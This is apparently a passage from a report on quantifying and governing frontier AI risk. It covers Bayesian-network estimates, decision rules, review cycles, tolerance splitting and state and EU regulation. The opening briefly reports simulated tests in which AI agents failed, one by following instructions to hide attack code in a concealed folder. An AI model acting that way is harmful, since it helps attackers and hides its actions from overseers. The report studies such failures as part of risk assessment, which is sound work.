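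To validate the score, Huang and colleagues built each simulated scenario around the same properties that the score measures, which makes a correlation more likely. Some scenarios also supplied the bad motive. In one, the instructions told the agent to save a copy of attack code in a hidden folder, so a failure may reflect obedience to harmful instructions rather than a goal of the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that they validated the score on contained simulations and that more realistic ones are needed.

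A correlation also can't show how large the risk is. If every model failed a thousand times less often in real use than in the simulations, the correlation would be the same. A developer could use the score to choose which of two models to examine more closely, but would need failure rates from real use to convert a score of 0.17 into a yearly probability.

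## From a probability to a finding that the developer is within its tolerance

Even a network that passed every test of validity would still give an uncertain result, so somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to accept and what the developer should do when the answer is unclear.

### The chance of harm and the chance of a breach

Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% yearly chance of an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Ten experts each supply numbers for its network, which returns these yearly risks:

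0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.7%, 0.9%, 0.9%, 2%, 6%

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of such an attack in the coming year is the mean of their estimates, 1.2%. The median is 0.6%. A developer would find that it exceeds its tolerance if it used the mean, but not if it used the median.

The two differ because the estimates have a long upper tail. A risk can't be less than zero, but it can be many times higher than most experts think.

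Real estimates can have much longer tails. SaferAI's 90% range for yearly losses from small-business ransomware, with the AI of late 2025, ran from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion. If we assume a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the median is about $122 million. The mean is

$122 million × e^(σ²/2) = $440 million

where σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 1.6. With a tolerance of $300 million in expected losses, the choice between mean and median would again decide the finding.

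We can also estimate the chance that the true risk, meaning the one somebody with much better information would calculate, is above the 1% tolerance. Two of the ten experts put the risk above 1%, so the chance of a breach is 20%.

The chance of a breach is different from the chance of an attack. Suppose all ten of another developer's experts put the risk of an attack at 1.1%. The chance of a breach is then 100%, but the chance of an attack is slightly lower than the first developer's 1.2%. A regulator that looked only at the chance of a breach would rate the second developer as worse, even though it is slightly safer.

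A tolerance therefore has to specify which quantity it limits. It could require the mean yearly risk to stay below 1%, or require 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1%, which is stricter when the experts disagree widely. If the aim is to limit how often harm happens, the mean is the right choice, because the chance of harm already includes uncertainty about the risk.

### When to act

The chance of a breach is more useful for deciding whether to respond now or wait for better evidence. Let p be the chance of a breach, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper if

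p > F / (F + M)

In the example, the developer could add a safeguard for $25 million, but the money would be wasted if the developer is already within its tolerance. We assume that if it waits, the next review will reveal any breach and it will then have to buy the safeguard anyway. The cost of missing a breach is therefore the extra damage before that review.

The two experts who see a breach put the risk at 4% on average, three percentage points above the developer's tolerance. If an attack causes $5 billion in damage, a year in breach costs an expected $150 million (3% × $5 billion).

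| Next review | Cost of a miss | Act if the chance of a breach exceeds | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a year | $150 million | 14% | $20 million | $30 million |
| In six months | $75 million | 25% | $20 million | $15 million |

If the chance of a breach is 20%, the developer should act now when the next review is a year away, but it can wait when the review is six months away. Frequent reviews limit the damage from waiting only if they can detect a breach. If they often miss breaches, the damage continues and the developer should act sooner.

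The rule requires only the ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is, so it can be applied without putting a price on deaths, which many people would refuse to do. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance of a breach exceeds 1%.

The ratio also depends on whose losses count. A developer pays for its own false alarms, while most of the damage from a miss falls on other people. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, a year-long miss would cost it $15 million, and it would not act until the chance of a breach exceeded 63%. A developer that looks only at its own costs will therefore wait too long, so a regulator or another body that counts the victims' losses should set the ratio.

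Experts are divided on whether a risk estimate should trigger a fixed response. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the risk threshold, received an average rating of 0, mainly because respondents considered risk estimates unreliable. They agreed much more (1.49) that the developer should examine such a system further before deploying it. If the estimates are too poor for either approach, a regulator could use common minimum test scores instead.

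The respondents also supported having two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one requires no further safeguards. Between the two, the developer should keep adding safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, a developer whose risk is 0.95% would still have to look for more safeguards.

A developer can also allow for uncertainty with a safety margin, for instance by requiring the mean to stay below 0.5% instead of 1%. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires a margin but doesn't fix its size. The margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The mean already includes any doubts the experts expressed in their estimates, so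 the margin should mainly cover what they left out, such as attacks that nobody modelled.

### A review cycle

The same chapter sets out a timetable that would suit a network. A developer carries out a full assessment before it releases a model. It then sends the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, that model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

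Some events require an earlier update, such as new tools or further training that materially change what the model can do, a serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model, or evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. If the developer plans a material change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

Companies' own frameworks are often vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on how clearly they specify the frequency of capability tests, and seven scored 10% or below. The framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company, was among the clearest, specifying tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

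A developer that uses a network should also freeze a numbered version before new evidence arrives. The frozen version includes the diagram, the probabilities, the method for combining the experts' answers and the rule for acting. The developer enters the evidence into this version and records the result before it revises anything. An invented record might look like this:

| Network | Evidence | Yearly risk |
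|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | Spring | 0.8% |
| Version 4 | Autumn | 1.3% |
| Version 5 | Autumn | 0.9% |

The new evidence raised the estimated risk by 0.5 percentage points, and revising the network then lowered it by 0.4. Without the middle row, outsiders would see only a small increase and would not learn that the estimate was above the developer's 1% tolerance before the revision. The revision may have been a good one, but the developer should have to explain it.

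The EU chapter requires a log of how and why each report or framework changed, with a version number and a date. Stelling and colleagues give examples of why this is needed. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but it dropped this commitment in its August version. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that accelerate AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company clearly justified the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

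Separate groups should review the network's structure and its probabilities. Specialists in how attacks happen could check the arrows and look for missing attacks once a year, and again after any incident that the network doesn't fit. The other group would check the probabilities at every review. Neither group should see the final risk estimate until it has submitted its corrections, because reviewers may stop looking for errors once the result seems acceptable.

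### Dividing a tolerance

The EU chapter also requires developers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk from the model are acceptable. A developer with a tolerance of 1% a year could allow 0.4% for cyberattacks, 0.2% for biological weapons and 0.2% for loss of control, and keep 0.2% for dangers its networks leave out.

Dividing a tolerance among models is harder because attackers can choose which one to use. If the same criminals would use either of two models, withdrawing one hardly reduces the risk, and adding the two estimates would count the same attacks twice. If one model mainly helps criminals and the other mainly helps states, the estimates can be added. The developer can handle both cases by building one network in which attackers can use any of the developer's models, then calculating how much withdrawing each model would reduce the risk.

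However, this method can miss a large risk that several developers create together. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models. The yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 0.5% if none of the models is available and 4% if at least one is. If any one developer withdrew its model, the chance would still be 4%. Each developer is therefore within a tolerance of 1 percentage point for added risk, although together they have added 3.5 percentage points.

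Dividing the increase equally doesn't solve the problem, because each developer's share would be 0.7 percentage points, which is still within its own tolerance. To bring the total down, somebody has to set a limit for all five together. If that limit were one percentage point, each developer would be allowed 0.2 points, and all five would be exceeding that. No developer can impose such a limit on the others, and a regulator would have to recalculate the allowances when a sixth developer entered the market.

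Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Stelling and colleagues also report concerns that such clauses could lead companies to lower their standards together. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example, a developer that withdrew its model alone would lose its customers without making anyone safer.

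### Who chooses the numbers

Developers currently set their own tolerances. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code allows this but requires developers to fix their criteria in advance, so that they can't relax the criteria just before a release. Setting criteria in advance is ordinary practice in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places this step in the planning stage, before risk analysis.

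The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were especially worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies downplaying risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

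A developer can downplay a risk without making any single implausible claim. In the example network, the yearly risk after a positive test was 1.78%. The table shows five small changes to the network's inputs, all well within the ranges assumed plausible in the earlier sensitivity analysis.

| Input | Original | Adjusted | Yearly risk if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the ability | 10% | 7% | 1.49% |
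| Chance of a positive test without the ability | 15% | 20% | 1.56% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 7% | 1.57% |
| Chance of an attack if the model has the ability and the safeguards hold | 2% | 1.5% | 1.60% |
| Chance of an attack without the ability | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.71% |

No single change brings the risk close to the tolerance of 1%, but all five together reduce it to 0.98%. A reviewer who considered the changes one at a time might accept them all, but would learn more from their direction. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower the risk, all five would lower it only about 3% of the time. Banks had a similar incentive to lower their estimates when they could use their own models to set their capital for operational risk. The Basel Committee's standards no longer allow this.

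The choice of experts can matter even more. If the developer with ten experts had not invited the one whose estimate was 6%, its mean risk would have been 0.67% instead of 1.2%. It might leave out such an expert without meaning to deceive anyone, by inviting only people it has worked with before. An outside body could choose the panel instead.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind the inputs. Under the EU chapter, the AI Office receives each report unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report has to include at least five examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, chosen at random so that the developer can't show only the reassuring ones. The office can ask for more examples.

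The chapter recommends that the executive who monitors risk inside the company should not also run research or product development. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies, few had described such a role, and only Anthropic had documented a dedicated risk executive in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised roughly yearly outside reviews, but limited them to whether it had followed its procedures. No company committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

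### How often companies state a tolerance in numbers

All of this assumes that the developer has set a numerical tolerance. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks on 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The highest scores for defining a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI.

OpenAI's 2025 framework came fairly close to a numerical tolerance by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But, like the other companies, OpenAI did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Numbers were also rare at the later stage of setting risk indicators, where eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical indicators.

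SaferAI, where the graders worked, based its grading criteria on a risk management framework its own researchers had proposed, and it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The grades cover written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI graded. Still, checking whether a document states an acceptable probability of harm takes little judgment.

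In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' frameworks with the EU code's measure on acceptable risk. It found no public framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words. xAI's thresholds were numerical, but they were test scores, which can't be compared directly with the yearly risk that a Bayesian network estimates.

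### What the law requires

The EU code comes closest to requiring a probability model. It is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". But they may express the result in words, such as "moderate", an example the European Commission gives. They must judge each risk against measurable levels, but can define those levels by capabilities alone. The code therefore permits a Bayesian network but doesn't require one. If networks became the state of the art, regulators might start to expect them.

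California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. They must also update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation.

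New York has amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers will have to review their frameworks at least once a year and that enforcement starts in January 2027. Both states' legislatures wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Developers need some estimate of the risk to do that, but the passage is a statement of intent and doesn't prescribe a method.

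Illinois's SB 315 generally follows the other two states' laws but adds yearly independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days.

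California's law largely lets developers choose how to assess risk, and the other two states follow its approach. A developer can therefore probably comply with all three states' laws without a probability model.

The Illinois audit could still make a network more useful. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report has to describe whether the developer complied with the law's provisions on frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to keep the mean yearly risk below 1%, calculated with a specified version of a network, the auditor could rerun the calculation and question the inputs. If the developer promised only to keep risks "acceptable", the auditor would have much less to check. But stating a number makes it easier for an auditor to find that the developer has broken its promise, so each developer has a reason to stay vague unless the law requires all of them to state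 one.
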